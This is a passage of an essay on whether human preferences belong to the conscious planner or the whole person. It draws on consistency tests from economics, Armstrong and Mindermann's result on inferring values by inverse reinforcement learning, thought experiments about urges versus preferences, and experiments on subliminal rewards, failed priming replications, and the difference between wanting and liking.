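People who have been drinking are a more interesting case, because alcohol is well known for weakening resolutions. Burghart, Glimcher and Lazzaro (2013), in *An expected utility maximizer walks into a bar*, tested customers at a bar and measured their blood alcohol. According to Nathan E. Science (2014), in *An economist walks into a bar*, 317 customers chose between combinations of sliders and dumplings or between cash lotteries. People well over the legal limit for driving satisfied GARP about as often as sober people did, but women's rankings of the options changed with drinking. Sober women avoided risk more than men did, but women were more willing to take risks the more they had drunk. Men's attitude to risk didn't vary with alcohol.

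If the reflecting planner alone ranked outcomes, we might expect drinkers' choices to become erratic as alcohol impaired the planner. Apparently they didn't. This is only weak evidence against that version of the conscious-self view, because choosing dumplings probably doesn't need much planning and the drinkers were still conscious. Bregu, Deck and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Effects of Alcohol Use on Economic Decision Making* that people also choose whether and when to drink. Those who drink heavily at a bar may differ from those who don't in other ways. In the paper's laboratory experiment, alcohol made people more cooperative, and more generous when dividing money with someone else.

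A drinker's choices could satisfy GARP at midnight and again at noon the next day, even if the two sets of choices contradicted each other. This is much closer to the student's problem. She may have one orderly ranking at noon and another at ten, and pooling her choices would make her look confused.

### A utility function for every minute

One way to remove all such contradictions is to let the utility function depend on the time. If $x_t$ is whatever she chose at time t, define

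$$U_t(x) = 1 \text{ if } x = x_t, \text{ and } U_t(x) = 0 \text{ otherwise}.$$

Nothing she could have chosen at time t scores more than $x_t$, so she maximised $U_t$.

That is the whole proof, and it works for any behaviour, including a willow's. Requiring her to prefer more fruit to less doesn't help. We can suppose that she valued an orange at exactly twice as much as an apple on Monday, and an apple at exactly twice as much as an orange on Tuesday. Then all £8 baskets would have been equally good to her each day, including the one she bought.

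Economists face a version of this problem when they study shopping records. *Testing consumer theory* explains that an apparent violation of the theory might reflect a change in taste, or the shopper might still have food left from last week. A laboratory experiment avoids much of this by collecting all the choices in one sitting. This makes the test fair, but it can't show whether a person chooses differently at noon and at ten at night.

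To keep those hours, a defender of the whole-person view has to let the ranking depend on the person's state rather than on the time. Choi and colleagues describe the general case, in which choices still satisfy GARP if a hidden factor in the utility function stays fixed, but might not if it changes. The defender therefore has to measure that factor independently of the person's choices and observe several choices at each of its values.

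The student's budget could be her time. On some evenings her tutor supplies a summary that halves the time a chapter takes, and on others a slow connection doubles the time a thread takes. These changes act as price changes. If the observer also records how she slept, he can sort sixty evenings into, say, three levels of tiredness and apply GARP within each level. Her ranking should be the same whenever she is at the same level. Using three levels gives her many opportunities to contradict the theory, but she would have none if each evening had its own level.

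If she passes, we'd know that a state-dependent ranking describes what she does, which would help us predict her. But someone who holds the conscious-self view could accept all the data and say that on tired evenings her planner fails to control what she does. The observer would have no further choices to offer as evidence against this.

### Splitting behaviour into aims and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this isn't a peculiarity of the student. They were interested in inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches what someone does and infers what reward she is pursuing. They describe a person with two things that nobody can observe directly. One is a reward function R, which gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. The other is a planner p, which takes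 a reward function and produces behaviour. The planner contains all her skill, and all her biases. Her policy π, a full list of what she does in every situation, is the result of applying one to the other:

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine has a perfect model of her policy π, so it could predict her every action. They then prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores its reward function and always produces π. Since this works for every reward function R, her behaviour doesn't rule out any of them.

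Many pairs of planner and reward function R fit the student's evening. She may want to study but have a planner that becomes short-sighted after nine o'clock, which is how she would explain it herself. She may want nothing, with R equal to zero everywhere, and have a planner that runs through her usual behaviour, which makes her a behaviour-executor. Or she may be perfectly rational and get a reward of 1 for whatever she does, including browsing at ten and telling her friends that she'd rather be studying. This third pair is the minute-by-minute utility function again, with situations in place of times. She may even hate everything she does and reliably pick the worst option.

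Most people would dismiss all but the first of these as silly, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule them out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. For any pair that fits the student, applying p to R reproduces her behaviour, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Each of the silly pairs is just a description of her behaviour with a line or two of code added, so it is about as simple as any pair could be.

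The sensible pair has to contain more, because it must specify which parts of her behaviour are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment, people's bids for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account would have to state how strong this bias is for each person, and why it seems to affect bids for chocolate more than bids for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible pairs are more complex. In support, they point to this kind of detail, to how much people's judgements of what is rational vary, and to the long failure to find a simple account. They also admit that a sufficiently strange programming language could make any pair look short.

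Another of their results doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse it back, the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer. So we can't use simplicity to distinguish a student who wants a law degree and pursues it imperfectly from one who wants above all not to get a degree, but plans so badly that she keeps going to the library.

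People work out what others want from their behaviour every day. The blog post *It's as if you went into a bathroom in a bar* (2014) makes fun of economists who explain people's dislike of small risks by the declining value of extra money. It compares them to someone who sees a man urinating on his own shoes and infers that he likes having wet shoes. Bad aim is the obvious explanation because we already have views about what people want from going to the bathroom. Armstrong and Mindermann call such views normative assumptions, and argue that people must share many of them, since they often agree about who is being irrational. But the agreement is incomplete. Americans and Indians in one study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people asked about a puzzle in decision theory sometimes changed their minds about which answer was rational after hearing an argument.

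The usual response is to build in assumptions. The simplest is that people are rational apart from random noise, so they choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If the student browses on four evenings out of five, a machine using this rule will estimate that browsing is worth ln 4, or about 1.4 units, more to her than studying. If the pattern held, watching another hundred evenings would only make that estimate more certain. The rule works for random slips, but it treats any mistake somebody makes regularly as a preference.

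Researchers can also give the machine a list of biases and have it infer her biases and preferences together. Owain Evans and colleagues did this with hyperbolic discounting. Given Ainslie's formula, a machine could infer from the student's reversals that she values tomorrow's seminar at 12 and tonight's browsing at 5. But if its list included tiredness and not delay, it might fit the same evenings nearly as well and conclude that studying is worth nothing to her at ten at night. A more flexible method, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a promising first try, starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit her choices. Researchers then have to assume less, though the starting point is still an assumption.

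Others have hoped to explain biases away as sensible shortcuts for a brain with limited time and energy in the environment where it evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this would require people to have roughly the same goals as evolution, which they plainly don't.

The theorem is about behaviour, but one could also examine the student's brain. A system that consults a stored goal differs physically from one that reads its next move off a list, even if the two always act alike. This seems to me the most serious limit on the result. Still, someone would have to decide which of her brain activity counts as reward and which as planning. If Byrnes is right that ranking one career above another takes both the steering subsystem and the learning subsystem, there may be no clear way to separate reward from planning.

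### Cookies, astronauts and heroin

People who think they can tell a real preference from a mere urge usually have some further test in mind. In his 2011 argument comparing the unconscious to a tornado, Alexander imagined being on a diet with a cookie in front of him and an urge to eat it. If there were instead a red button that would teleport a cookie from the shop into his stomach, he'd have no urge to press it. If a green button would remove his urge to eat cookies, he'd press it without hesitation. And if somebody took the cookie away and distracted him until he forgot about it, he wouldn't be angry later about missing it.

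Little Timmy, who wants to be an astronaut, is different on all three counts. He'd press a button that made him an astronaut. He'd refuse to press a button that removed his wish, because then he would never become an astronaut. If someone distracted him until he missed the deadline for astronaut school, he'd be furious. Alexander concluded that Timmy has something like a preference, whereas the dieter has only an urge, which disappears when the situation changes.

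Heroin doesn't fit either pattern. Alexander had already conceded that people who want heroin will find new ways of getting it, so they'd presumably press the red button. But another commenter observed that he would also press the green one and consider the problem solved, whereas he wouldn't press a button that removed a desire for peace on earth. Pressing the red button therefore shows that someone is pursuing an outcome and not just reacting to a cue, which makes them an optimiser, while refusing the green one shows that they want to keep the desire. The heroin addict, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, would be glad to be rid of his craving, even though it steers him towards heroin as effectively as Timmy's dream steers Timmy towards space.

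The green button also gives odd results for harmless desires. Someone who enjoys coffee might not mind losing the taste for it, since she'd save money and sleep better, but she may still really want the cup she has just ordered. Her desire for coffee matters to her only while she has it. Many ordinary desires are like that, though Timmy's dream and a mother's wish for her children to do well are not.

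What the student's choice reveals depends largely on what the red button gives her. If it put tonight's threads straight into her memory, she might not press it, which would suggest that she browses for relief and not for information. A button that gave her a law degree would probably tempt her, but it would also tempt someone who only wanted to please her father. Offering her an understanding of contract law without a certificate would reveal more. One commenter on *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* said that he wanted to have done his homework but didn't want to be doing it. People like him would press any button that skipped the work, so their reluctance to study shows only how they feel about the work.

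Her answer may also depend on when she gets the offer. At noon she might press the green button and be rid of Reddit for ever. At ten she might hesitate, like the commenter who avoided techniques against procrastination in case they worked. He explained that at some level he wanted to mess about on the internet. By Alexander's own standard, an urge starts to look like a preference when it leads someone to avoid whatever might remove it. If we count only her noon answer, we assume from the start that the planner is the one to believe.

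Nobody has such buttons, as one commenter complained, but people do similar things. Someone who takes a drug to reduce her appetite is doing something like pressing a green button, and so is the student when she asks a friend to change her password.

### Guns and broken feet

Caplan's test, as a commenter on Alexander's post described it, is whether a hand-washer would stop if someone held a gun to her head. If she would, her washing counts as a preference.

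The same commenter passed on the objection that a person with a broken foot could climb a flight of stairs under the same threat. Caplan's reasoning would imply that her foot isn't injured and that she merely prefers to stay on the ground floor.

This is a good objection, but it doesn't make the test useless. The test still distinguishes hand-washing and browsing from things that no incentive will change, such as a seizure or the blue-minimizing robot's firing. The broken foot shows that someone can respond to a large enough incentive and still have something badly wrong with them. The injury makes climbing the stairs painful, but the threat is worse than the pain. Similarly, stopping may cause the hand-washer terrible anxiety, which she'd accept to stay alive. Calling the result a preference leaves out the anxiety, which is what she would like treated.

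The test also helps the cynic less than it first appears to. The student would stop browsing if someone threatened her with a gun, but she would also stop studying. If yielding to the threat proved that she had preferred what she was doing before, it would prove a preference for studying as well as for browsing.

Smaller incentives might tell us more. If £5 is enough to send her back to her textbook at ten o'clock, Reddit is neither a powerful force hijacking her actions nor something she deeply wants, so both sides' explanations are weak. If it takes £500, the pull is strong. But as with the broken foot, the price alone can't show whether it reflects how much she enjoys browsing or how much it hurts her to open the book.

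Offering a person another way to get what she supposedly wants is sometimes more informative than giving her a stronger reason to stop. One defence of Caplan was that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder just want to be unusually certain. The commenter who suggested this didn't believe it, because people who wanted only certainty would look for it in various ways instead of repeating the same one. Another commenter thought that a person who has to lock the door nine times would be distressed to find he had locked it eleven times, although the extra locking ought to make him more certain. A third asked whether anyone had tried putting a camera over the stove so people could check it from their phones. If the camera stops a person's checking, the defence looks right for her, but if she still goes home to touch the knobs, it looks wrong. A friend could test the student in the same way,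 by offering her company or a nap and seeing whether she still reached for her phone.

All of these tests produce more behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to them as well. A perverse student who always chose what she hated would press the wrong buttons too. We can learn from the buttons only if we assume that people are fairly sensible when they consider a simple offer calmly. That assumption is reasonable, and much weaker than assuming they are sensible at ten at night with a phone in their hands, but we can't derive it from watching them.

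### A man and his guide dog

The economist Tom Cunningham has proposed using only inconsistencies in people's choices to detect influences they don't know about. His *On Unconscious Influences (Part 1)* (2017) compares the conscious mind to a blind man and the unconscious to his guide dog. The dog sees the crossing light and pulls. Suppose somebody tells the man that the light is broken and changes at random. He'd like to ignore it, but he can feel only the pull on the lead, which also reflects oncoming traffic and whatever else the dog has noticed. He can't tell how much of the pull is due to the light, so the light keeps influencing where he walks even though he knows it means nothing.

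Cunningham's main example is an employer who consciously wants to treat men and women alike but has an unconscious bias towards men. If we show him two identical CVs, one from a man and one from a woman, he sees that only the sex differs and says he is indifferent. If the CVs also differ in some other way, he feels drawn to the man and can't tell why. He picks a man with a PhD over a woman with an MBA, and a man with an MBA over a woman with a PhD.

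These answers can't come from a single ranking. Writing M and W for the man and the woman, we have

$$M_{\text{PhD}} \succ W_{\text{MBA}} \sim M_{\text{MBA}} \succ W_{\text{PhD}} \sim M_{\text{PhD}},$$

so the man with the PhD comes out above himself. This is the kind of cycle that GARP rules out, and Afriat's index would record only that the employer was somewhat inconsistent. Cunningham uses the pattern of the inconsistency to find out what is pulling him.

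The student could take the same test. She insists that having her phone nearby makes no difference to where she studies, and when we offer her the same library desk with and without it, she has no preference. But she picks the library with her phone over the café without it, and the café with her phone over the library without it. Part of her wants the phone, and she can't see this unless we hold everything else constant.

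Cunningham also suggests asking people how they would choose if some factor changed, and then changing it. The student could predict how long she'd browse with notifications turned off, and then turn them off. If notifications influence her unconsciously, she should predict badly, because she can't consult her unconscious about a situation she isn't in. But she might also predict badly because she doesn't realise how tired she'll be, so this version needs more care.

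He prefers these methods because he thinks the usual evidence is weak. Sweating palms and fast reactions may show that people have associations they don't report, but not that those associations affect their decisions. Asking people to explain their decisions has problems too. In one study of stockbrokers, the importance they gave to various factors correlated only 0.34 with the influence those factors had. But people can know why they did something and explain it badly, and when researchers repeat such experiments with better questions, participants often turn out to have known more than they first said.

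A consistent pull towards the phone or the man is good evidence of an influence that the person doesn't acknowledge, but it doesn't show that the influence has an aim. A guide dog may want to get to the park, or it may just have a habit of turning left. To find out which, we'd have to block the usual route and see whether the dog looks for another.

It also doesn't show that the person is unaware of the influence. An employer who knows that he prefers men, and is ashamed of it, would also claim to be indifferent between identical CVs and use the PhD as an excuse when he could. This is Caplan's cynical explanation applied to hiring, where it makes a different prediction from unawareness. If the employer is hiding his preference, he should start choosing the man from identical CVs once he's sure that nobody will find out, whereas privacy should make no difference if he doesn't know about it.

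## Experiments on what directs action

Tom Cunningham's puzzles with CVs can show that something is influencing an employer without his knowledge, but not how much of people's behaviour is influenced in this way. Psychologists have tried to find out by changing one thing in a person's mind at a time. They might strengthen her intention, or show her a reward too briefly for her to notice, and then measure what she does.

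### What each view predicts

Scott Alexander claimed in 2009 that the unconscious determines what people do. Taken literally, this means that a stronger intention to study should change what the student says about her plans but not how she spends her evening. If the planner sets a person's goals, how she spends her evening should change too.

The two main views also disagree about rewards she isn't aware of. On the whole-person view, she does much of her evaluating unconsciously, so she might well try harder for a large reward than a small one without knowing it, and how much harder should depend on her state. On the conscious-self view, unconscious processes can influence what she does, but they shouldn't weigh up rewards. They should work more like the blue-minimizing robot, producing the response a cue has always produced, even when that response no longer gets her anything.

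Some defenders of the conscious self think that feelings are what move people. They should expect a person to work no harder for a drug than for a placebo that feels the same.

None of these predictions is about whose ranking ought to count. Most of the experiments bear on what causes action, and a few bear on that evaluative question.

### Stronger intentions

People who intend to do something are more likely to do it. *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, a review by Paschal Sheeran and Thomas Webb, puts the average correlation at 0.53, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. This doesn't show that intentions cause behaviour, since someone who already runs every morning will also intend to run tomorrow.

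Webb and Sheeran had earlier collected 47 experiments to test whether strengthening people's intentions changes their behaviour. In each experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened an intention or to a control group. Webb and Sheeran measured the effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. The treatments changed intentions by 0.66 but behaviour by only 0.36. The average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75 percent of the control group, but did more of the intended behaviour than only about 64 percent.

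So conscious intentions do affect what people do, and Alexander's claim is wrong if taken literally. But the effect is modest, and even 0.36 may be too high. A course that persuades people to exercise may also teach them to use the machines, and some may exercise more for that reason alone. When Rhodes and Dickau pooled experiments on exercise in 2012, they found a weaker relationship. On the other hand, someone can intend to exercise and then catch flu. That also weakens the link between intention and behaviour, but it doesn't show that another part of her wanted to avoid exercise.

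People are more likely to reach a goal if they decide in advance when and where they'll act on it. The student might tell herself, "If I've finished the washing-up, then I'll open the textbook at my desk." Psychologists call this an implementation intention. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that it links a cue to a response and so delegates control to the situation. They cite a meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of 94 studies with over 8,000 participants and found that such plans helped people reach their goals, with an average effect size of 0.65. A later analysis of 642 tests found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66 for different kinds of outcome. Plans worked better when people were highly motivated, used the if-then form and rehearsed them. A plan might therefore help a student who is just tired at ten o'clock, but probably not one who lost interest in law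 in March.

If Gollwitzer and Oettingen are right about how these plans work, the student's planner controls what she does at ten by setting up a small behaviour-executor at noon. She may then open the book with hardly a thought. An experimenter who looked only at her thoughts at that moment would attribute her studying to habit and miss the conscious thought that created the habit.

George Ainslie's account of bargaining with one's later selves suggests another explanation. A vague resolution to study tonight makes it easy for her to allow herself an exception, whereas with an if-then plan she knows exactly when she has broken it. The plan would then work because breaking it sets a bad precedent. A researcher could test the two explanations against each other by distracting her as she finishes the washing-up. If the cue triggers the response automatically, she should go to her desk anyway,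 but a promise can help her only if she thinks of it.

### Coins too brief to see

Pessiglione and colleagues (2007), in *How the Brain Translates Money into Force*, had 18 people lie in a brain scanner and squeeze a handgrip for money. At the start of each trial, a picture of a £1 or 1p coin flashed up for 17, 50 or 100 milliseconds, between two patterned images that made it harder to see. The participant then squeezed, and a thermometer on the screen showed how hard. Participants believed that the higher the level rose, the larger the share of the coin they would keep, but everyone actually received £30.

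At 100 milliseconds, people saw the coins. At the two shorter durations, they said they saw almost nothing, but they still squeezed harder for pounds than for pennies. At 50 milliseconds, pounds also produced a stronger skin response, a sign of emotional arousal, and a stronger response in the ventral pallidum, a structure deep in the brain that helps turn expected rewards into effort. The same structure responded when people could see the coins.

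This is evidence about the evaluative question as well as the causal one. Something in these people apparently ranked a pound above a penny and matched their effort to the difference, although they couldn't report that difference. But they had read the instructions and knew that they were playing for coins and should squeeze on every trial. The unseen coin changed only how hard they pursued a goal that they had already adopted consciously.

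### How to tell that someone is unaware

In a 2014 review, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that many claims about unconscious influences rest on poor tests of awareness. Researchers often ask about the wrong thing, ask too late, or use questions that can't detect partial awareness. For example, someone who glimpsed copper might sincerely say she hadn't seen a coin.

Pessiglione and colleagues anticipated some of this. After the squeezing task, they showed participants the same coins again and made them guess whenever they hadn't seen one. At 50 milliseconds, 12 of the 18 did better than chance, though as a group they reported seeing very little. Some of the brain and skin responses at that duration may therefore reflect a partial glimpse of the coin, so the researchers looked only at cases where a person's guesses were no better than chance, which left all 18 people at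 17 milliseconds and six at 50. In these cases, grip force and the response of the ventral pallidum were still higher for pounds.

Shanks later pointed out a problem with selecting unaware participants this way. Each participant saw 60 coins at each duration in the guessing test, and someone must get about 38 right to do significantly better than chance. Suppose a woman can partly see the coins, and would name 60 percent of them correctly in the long run. She still has about a two in three chance of getting fewer than 38 right on any one test and being classed as unaware. Selecting people by their low scores will therefore include some who can partly see the coins but had an unlucky test. Other researchers have objected that this argument could lead people to reject real unconscious influences, and Shanks and his colleagues have replied that it doesn't.

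The problem matters most for the six people at 50 milliseconds. At 17 milliseconds, nobody had to be excluded from the analysis, and the guesses in all the selected cases averaged 51 percent correct, so probably few people could see much. People squeezed harder for pounds at 17 milliseconds too, which is the experiment's best evidence for an unconscious effect. However, neither the brain scans nor the skin recordings showed a significant difference at that duration.

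Hinze, Uslu and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of subliminal incentives on goal-directed eye movements*, tried something similar with a less tiring task. Their 38 participants had eight seconds to look back and forth between the centre of a screen and as many surrounding targets as they could, for a share of either 50 cents or 1 cent. When the coin appeared for only 17 milliseconds, 23 of them could still identify it better than chance, showing how hard it is to keep a stimulus out of everyone's awareness. Among the other 15, a 50-cent coin still increased the number of eye movements, but not their speed. Over the whole group, the difference at that duration was small, about 31.7 eye movements per trial for 50 cents against 31.4 for 1 cent, and people didn't hit significantly more targets.

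Hinze and colleagues then ran a second experiment with 16 people, making the coins so faint that none of the participants could beat chance. The unseen 50-cent coins again increased the number of eye movements. Coins that people could see made no significant difference to that number, although they did affect speed. If seen and unseen rewards work in the same way, we'd expect the seen ones to have at least as large an effect. With only 16 people, this may be noise, and the effect of the unseen coins could be noise too.

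### What an unseen reward can't do

Unseen coins may make people try harder, but an optimiser would also take account of whether the effort could pay off. *When unconscious rewards boost cognitive task performance inefficiently* compared coins that participants could win with coins that they knew they couldn't. When people saw the coins, a high value improved their performance only if they could win the money. When they didn't see them, a high value improved performance even if there was no money to win, so people put in effort for nothing, rather like the robot firing at a hologram.

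The effect also seems to depend on the task being easy. In *Task Difficulty Regulates How Conscious and Unconscious Monetary Rewards Boost the Performance*, participants judged whether each item in a series matched one from a few steps earlier. Unseen high-value coins affected performance on the easy version of this memory task but not on the difficult one.

The results with unseen coins give the whole-person view some support, but less than they first seemed to. A process outside awareness may distinguish large rewards from small ones and raise effort accordingly. But it apparently doesn't check whether the effort is worthwhile, which is a large part of what we mean by weighing up options.

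Habits seemed more likely to work without awareness. Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025), in *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, tested this by teaching people to respond to four unfamiliar symbols. Each symbol led to one of two brands of ice cream. In each block of training, one brand earned them a point and the other lost them a point, so people learned to press the spacebar for two symbols and do nothing for the other two. They had 600 milliseconds to respond, and practised over 400 trials.

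The researchers then changed which ice creams were valuable, so that the trained response was now wrong for half the symbols. They gave no more feedback, to prevent people from learning new responses. When people could see the symbols, they made more mistakes on those whose correct response had changed, because the old habit interfered. In another stage, patterned images hid the symbols from awareness. The 75 people in the analysis did no better than chance in that stage. They also didn't lean towards the old responses, as they should have done if habits run without awareness.

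This counts against the idea that an unnoticed cue can set off a habit automatically, but it doesn't help the case for the planner much. When people saw the symbols, the habit still led them into mistakes, although they knew the new values and wanted the points. The habit apparently required them to notice the cue, but not to approve of the response. The student could likewise see her phone on the sofa and reach for it out of habit while thinking that she shouldn't.

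An hour's training is also a limited guide to a habit that someone has had for years. The participants had never seen the symbols before, whereas people have handled coins since childhood. In the grip experiment, people had also already decided to squeeze, and the coin only affected how hard. In the ice-cream experiment, the symbol had to determine whether they acted at all. Höhmann and colleagues mention a proposal that unseen cues can guide behaviour only when a person already has a suitable goal or plan, which would fit both results.

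### Words that were supposed to set goals

John Bargh and other social psychologists claimed that a few words or pictures could change what people did, or even give them a goal, without their knowing it. This is called behavioural priming. If it worked, it would be strong evidence that people can pursue aims their conscious minds never chose.

In Bargh's best-known experiment, published in 1996, students rearranged scrambled words into sentences. Those given words associated with old age then walked more slowly down a corridor. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), a critical review on a blog about the reliability of psychology, puts the effect size at 1.04 in the first study and 0.79 in the second, each with only 30 participants. After correcting for unpublished failures, the review estimates an effect size of 0.42 from the elderly-priming studies available by 2012, with a margin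 of error that includes zero. Even if 0.42 were right, a study of 30 people would find a significant effect only about one time in five, so the chance of two successes in a row would be about one in 25.

In 2012, Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with more people, measuring walking speed automatically instead of with a stopwatch, and found no effect. In a second experiment, they led some experimenters to expect the students to slow down and others to expect them to speed up. Students walked more slowly after the old-age words only when their experimenter expected it. Bargh replied that the experimenters in his own study hadn't known which students had received which words. If so, their expectations couldn't explain his result, but that wouldn't explain why Doyen's larger study found no effect.

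Bargh and colleagues reported in 2001 that seeing words such as "strive" and "attain" made people do better on a demanding mental task, and concluded that the words had activated a goal of performing well. Harris, Coburn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 98 people in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* (2013) and found that those who saw the achievement words did slightly worse. Bargh had reported a stronger effect after a five-minute delay, so Harris and colleagues added the delay, tested another 66 people and again found no effect.

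Other attempts to repeat priming experiments have mostly failed too. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, found 70 close replication attempts. Of the 18 whose team included one of the original researchers, 12 succeeded, with an average effect of 0.40. None of the other 52 succeeded, and their average effect was 0.002, with a margin of error of 0.03 either way.

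The original researchers may know things about running these experiments that they haven't managed to write down, but they probably just had more freedom to find what they expected. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had praised priming research in a bestselling book, asked its leading figures to settle the matter by repeating one another's studies, but they never did. When a journalist asked Bargh why he didn't run the walking study again, he said he didn't think anyone would believe him.

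Defenders of priming rely on larger collections of studies. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) combined 351 studies and found an average effect of 0.37, which remained stable after several adjustments for unpublished results. An earlier analysis, *On Priming Action* (Weingarten, Chen and colleagues), found an effect of about 0.33 to 0.35 in 133 studies, with larger effects for goals that people valued more. That difference would be important if it were reliable, because a goal should affect someone more if she values it, whereas a mere association between a word and an action needn't depend on what she wants.

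Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) objects that if researchers run many small studies and publish mainly the successes, the published record will exaggerate effects. A summary of that record will tend to exaggerate them too, and it is hard to correct for studies nobody can find. One solution is to look at preregistered studies, in which researchers commit to a design and analysis before seeing the results. According to Replication Index, the preregistered studies in Dai and colleagues' collection show an average effect of only 0.02. Dai and colleagues themselves describe an earlier analysis of money priming in which published and unpublished studies showed an effect but preregistered ones did not.

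Researchers still disagree about whether priming affects behaviour at work. Latham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship*, defend the effect, and say that an independent researcher found little sign of publication bias in an earlier version of their analysis. *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* argues that the field studies were too small and that the published ones are a biased sample. Until independent teams produce the effect in large preregistered studies, there's little reason to think that a poster saying "achieve" would get the student back to her textbook.

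This is a serious problem for the Association for Psychological Science article's view that people can plan and resist temptation without conscious thought, but less of a problem for the whole-person view. A person could evaluate many things outside awareness without getting new goals from words on a worksheet, and getting goals that way might serve her badly.

### Brain activity before a choice

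In the 1980s, the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet found that a slow build-up of brain activity, called the readiness potential, begins before people report deciding to move a finger. Many people took this to mean that the brain decides unconsciously before the person is aware of the decision. But Libet's participants had no reason to move at one moment rather than another. Maoz and colleagues (2019) compared such arbitrary choices with choices that mattered by having people pick between two charities. In some trials, the choice could determine which charity received a large donation, while in others both would get the same amount regardless. The readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but was absent, or nearly so, before the ones that mattered. One explanation is that it reflects random fluctuations in the brain, which settle the choice when a person has no reason to prefer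 either option. The sample was small, and the absence of one signal doesn't show that conscious thought made the important choices, because another unconscious process could have made them. But the result makes it hard to use Libet's finding as evidence about whether the student's conscious mind chooses her career.

### Wanting without liking

All these experiments separate what people do from what they are aware of. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who worked on the salt experiment, has spent much of his career separating wanting, the motivational pull of a reward, from liking, the pleasure of getting it, in animals. The two usually go together, so most people have no reason to distinguish them.

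Researchers can measure liking without asking anyone. Rats, apes and human babies lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. After researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' brains, the rats stopped eating and would have starved next to their food, but they still licked their lips when someone put sugar water into their mouths. Apparently they still liked food but no longer wanted it.

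The opposite change is possible too. As the 2011 forum post *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* explains, mice with unusually high dopamine levels work harder for sweet food and resist distractions better, but don't show more enjoyment when they eat it. In people, the amount of extra dopamine a drug releases correlates with how much they say they want more of the drug, not with how much they say they like it. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of their dopamine neurons, enjoy chocolate milk as much as others do. When researchers reduce people's dopamine or block its action, cocaine still feels good to them, but they want it less.

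Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson used this distinction to explain addiction. They proposed that repeated drug use can make the wanting system much more sensitive to drugs and to things associated with them. An addict may then want the drug more and more while enjoying it no more than before, or less. If that's right, his behaviour is a poor guide to how much pleasure the drug gives him.

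*Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* goes further and concludes that people desire things other than pleasure. It starts from a version of Robert Nozick's experience machine that would give someone extreme pleasure for the rest of a long life, alone in space. Most people say they'd refuse. One commenter replied that such answers are almost worthless, and pointed to people hooked on the computer game World of Warcraft who never planned to spend so much time on it.

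The author brings in the evidence about dopamine partly because people can be wrong about what they would do. A mouse with extra dopamine works harder for the same sugar, but this shows only that how strongly it wants something can change while its pleasure stays the same. It doesn't show that anyone values travel or friendship for its own sake. Another commenter similarly suggested that a better machine would stimulate wanting as well as liking, and that people might not object to it.

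### Morphine that nobody could feel

Lamb and colleagues (1991) tested the connection between feeling and effort more directly. Five former heroin addicts living on a research ward could earn an injection by pressing a lever about 3,000 times within 45 minutes. The injection contained either a placebo or one of several doses of morphine. The men soon stopped working for the placebo. At the lowest morphine dose, most kept pressing the lever, although their questionnaire answers were no different from those after the placebo.

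Michel Cabanac's treadmill experiment left open whether feelings produce choices. Lamb's experiment is a problem for anyone who thinks that felt pleasure explains what people do, because its participants worked for morphine but not for placebo when they apparently couldn't feel the difference. They weren't just repeating an old habit of injecting themselves, because then they should have worked for the placebo as well.

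However, there were only five of them, and Newell and Shanks's criticism applies to feelings as well as coins. A questionnaire about drug effects might not detect a slight easing of tension, especially if the person answering is used to much larger doses. A defender of felt pleasure can say that the morphine did feel slightly better but the questions were too crude to show it. This is possible, but the less noticeable a feeling is, the harder it is to believe that it made a man press a lever 3,000 times.

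Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) combined this approach with unseen pictures. They asked participants whether faces on a screen were male or female. Just before each face, they flashed another one, happy or angry, too briefly to notice. Participants then poured themselves a fruit drink. Those who had arrived thirsty poured and drank more after happy faces than after angry ones, but they reported no difference in mood. The faces had no such effect on people who weren't thirsty.

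The whole-person view predicts this result, since an influence that nobody noticed changed how much people drank, and the size of the change depended on their bodily state. But the result is less convincing because the experiment resembles many priming studies that have failed. The groups were small, and a difference that appears only among thirsty people is easier to find by chance than one that appears in everybody. Independent researchers would need to repeat the experiment with far more people before it could count as strong evidence. The evidence from dopamine doesn't depend on this experiment.

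### Can liking be unconscious too?

The lip-licking that Berridge uses to measure liking doesn't seem to require much of a brain. Babies born without most of their cortex respond to sweet and bitter tastes with much the same expressions as other babies. Rats also keep much the same reactions after surgeons disconnect the higher parts of their brains. Either these babies and rats feel conscious pleasure, or some liking is unconscious. The conscious-self view therefore may not be able to claim that liking is the true evaluation because it is conscious, while wanting is only an unconscious drive to act.

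Wanting can also be fully conscious, as cravings are. If the student kept scrolling long after she had stopped enjoying it, she would be aware of wanting it without liking it.

The brain doesn't separate wanting and liking very cleanly either. In rats, researchers have found single neurons in the ventral pallidum whose activity carries signals of wanting, liking and learning at different moments or in different ways. The same structure responded to pounds in the grip experiment, so we can't tell from its response whether people wanted the pound more or felt brief pleasure at it. This overlap also makes it harder to get round Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem by looking inside a person's brain.

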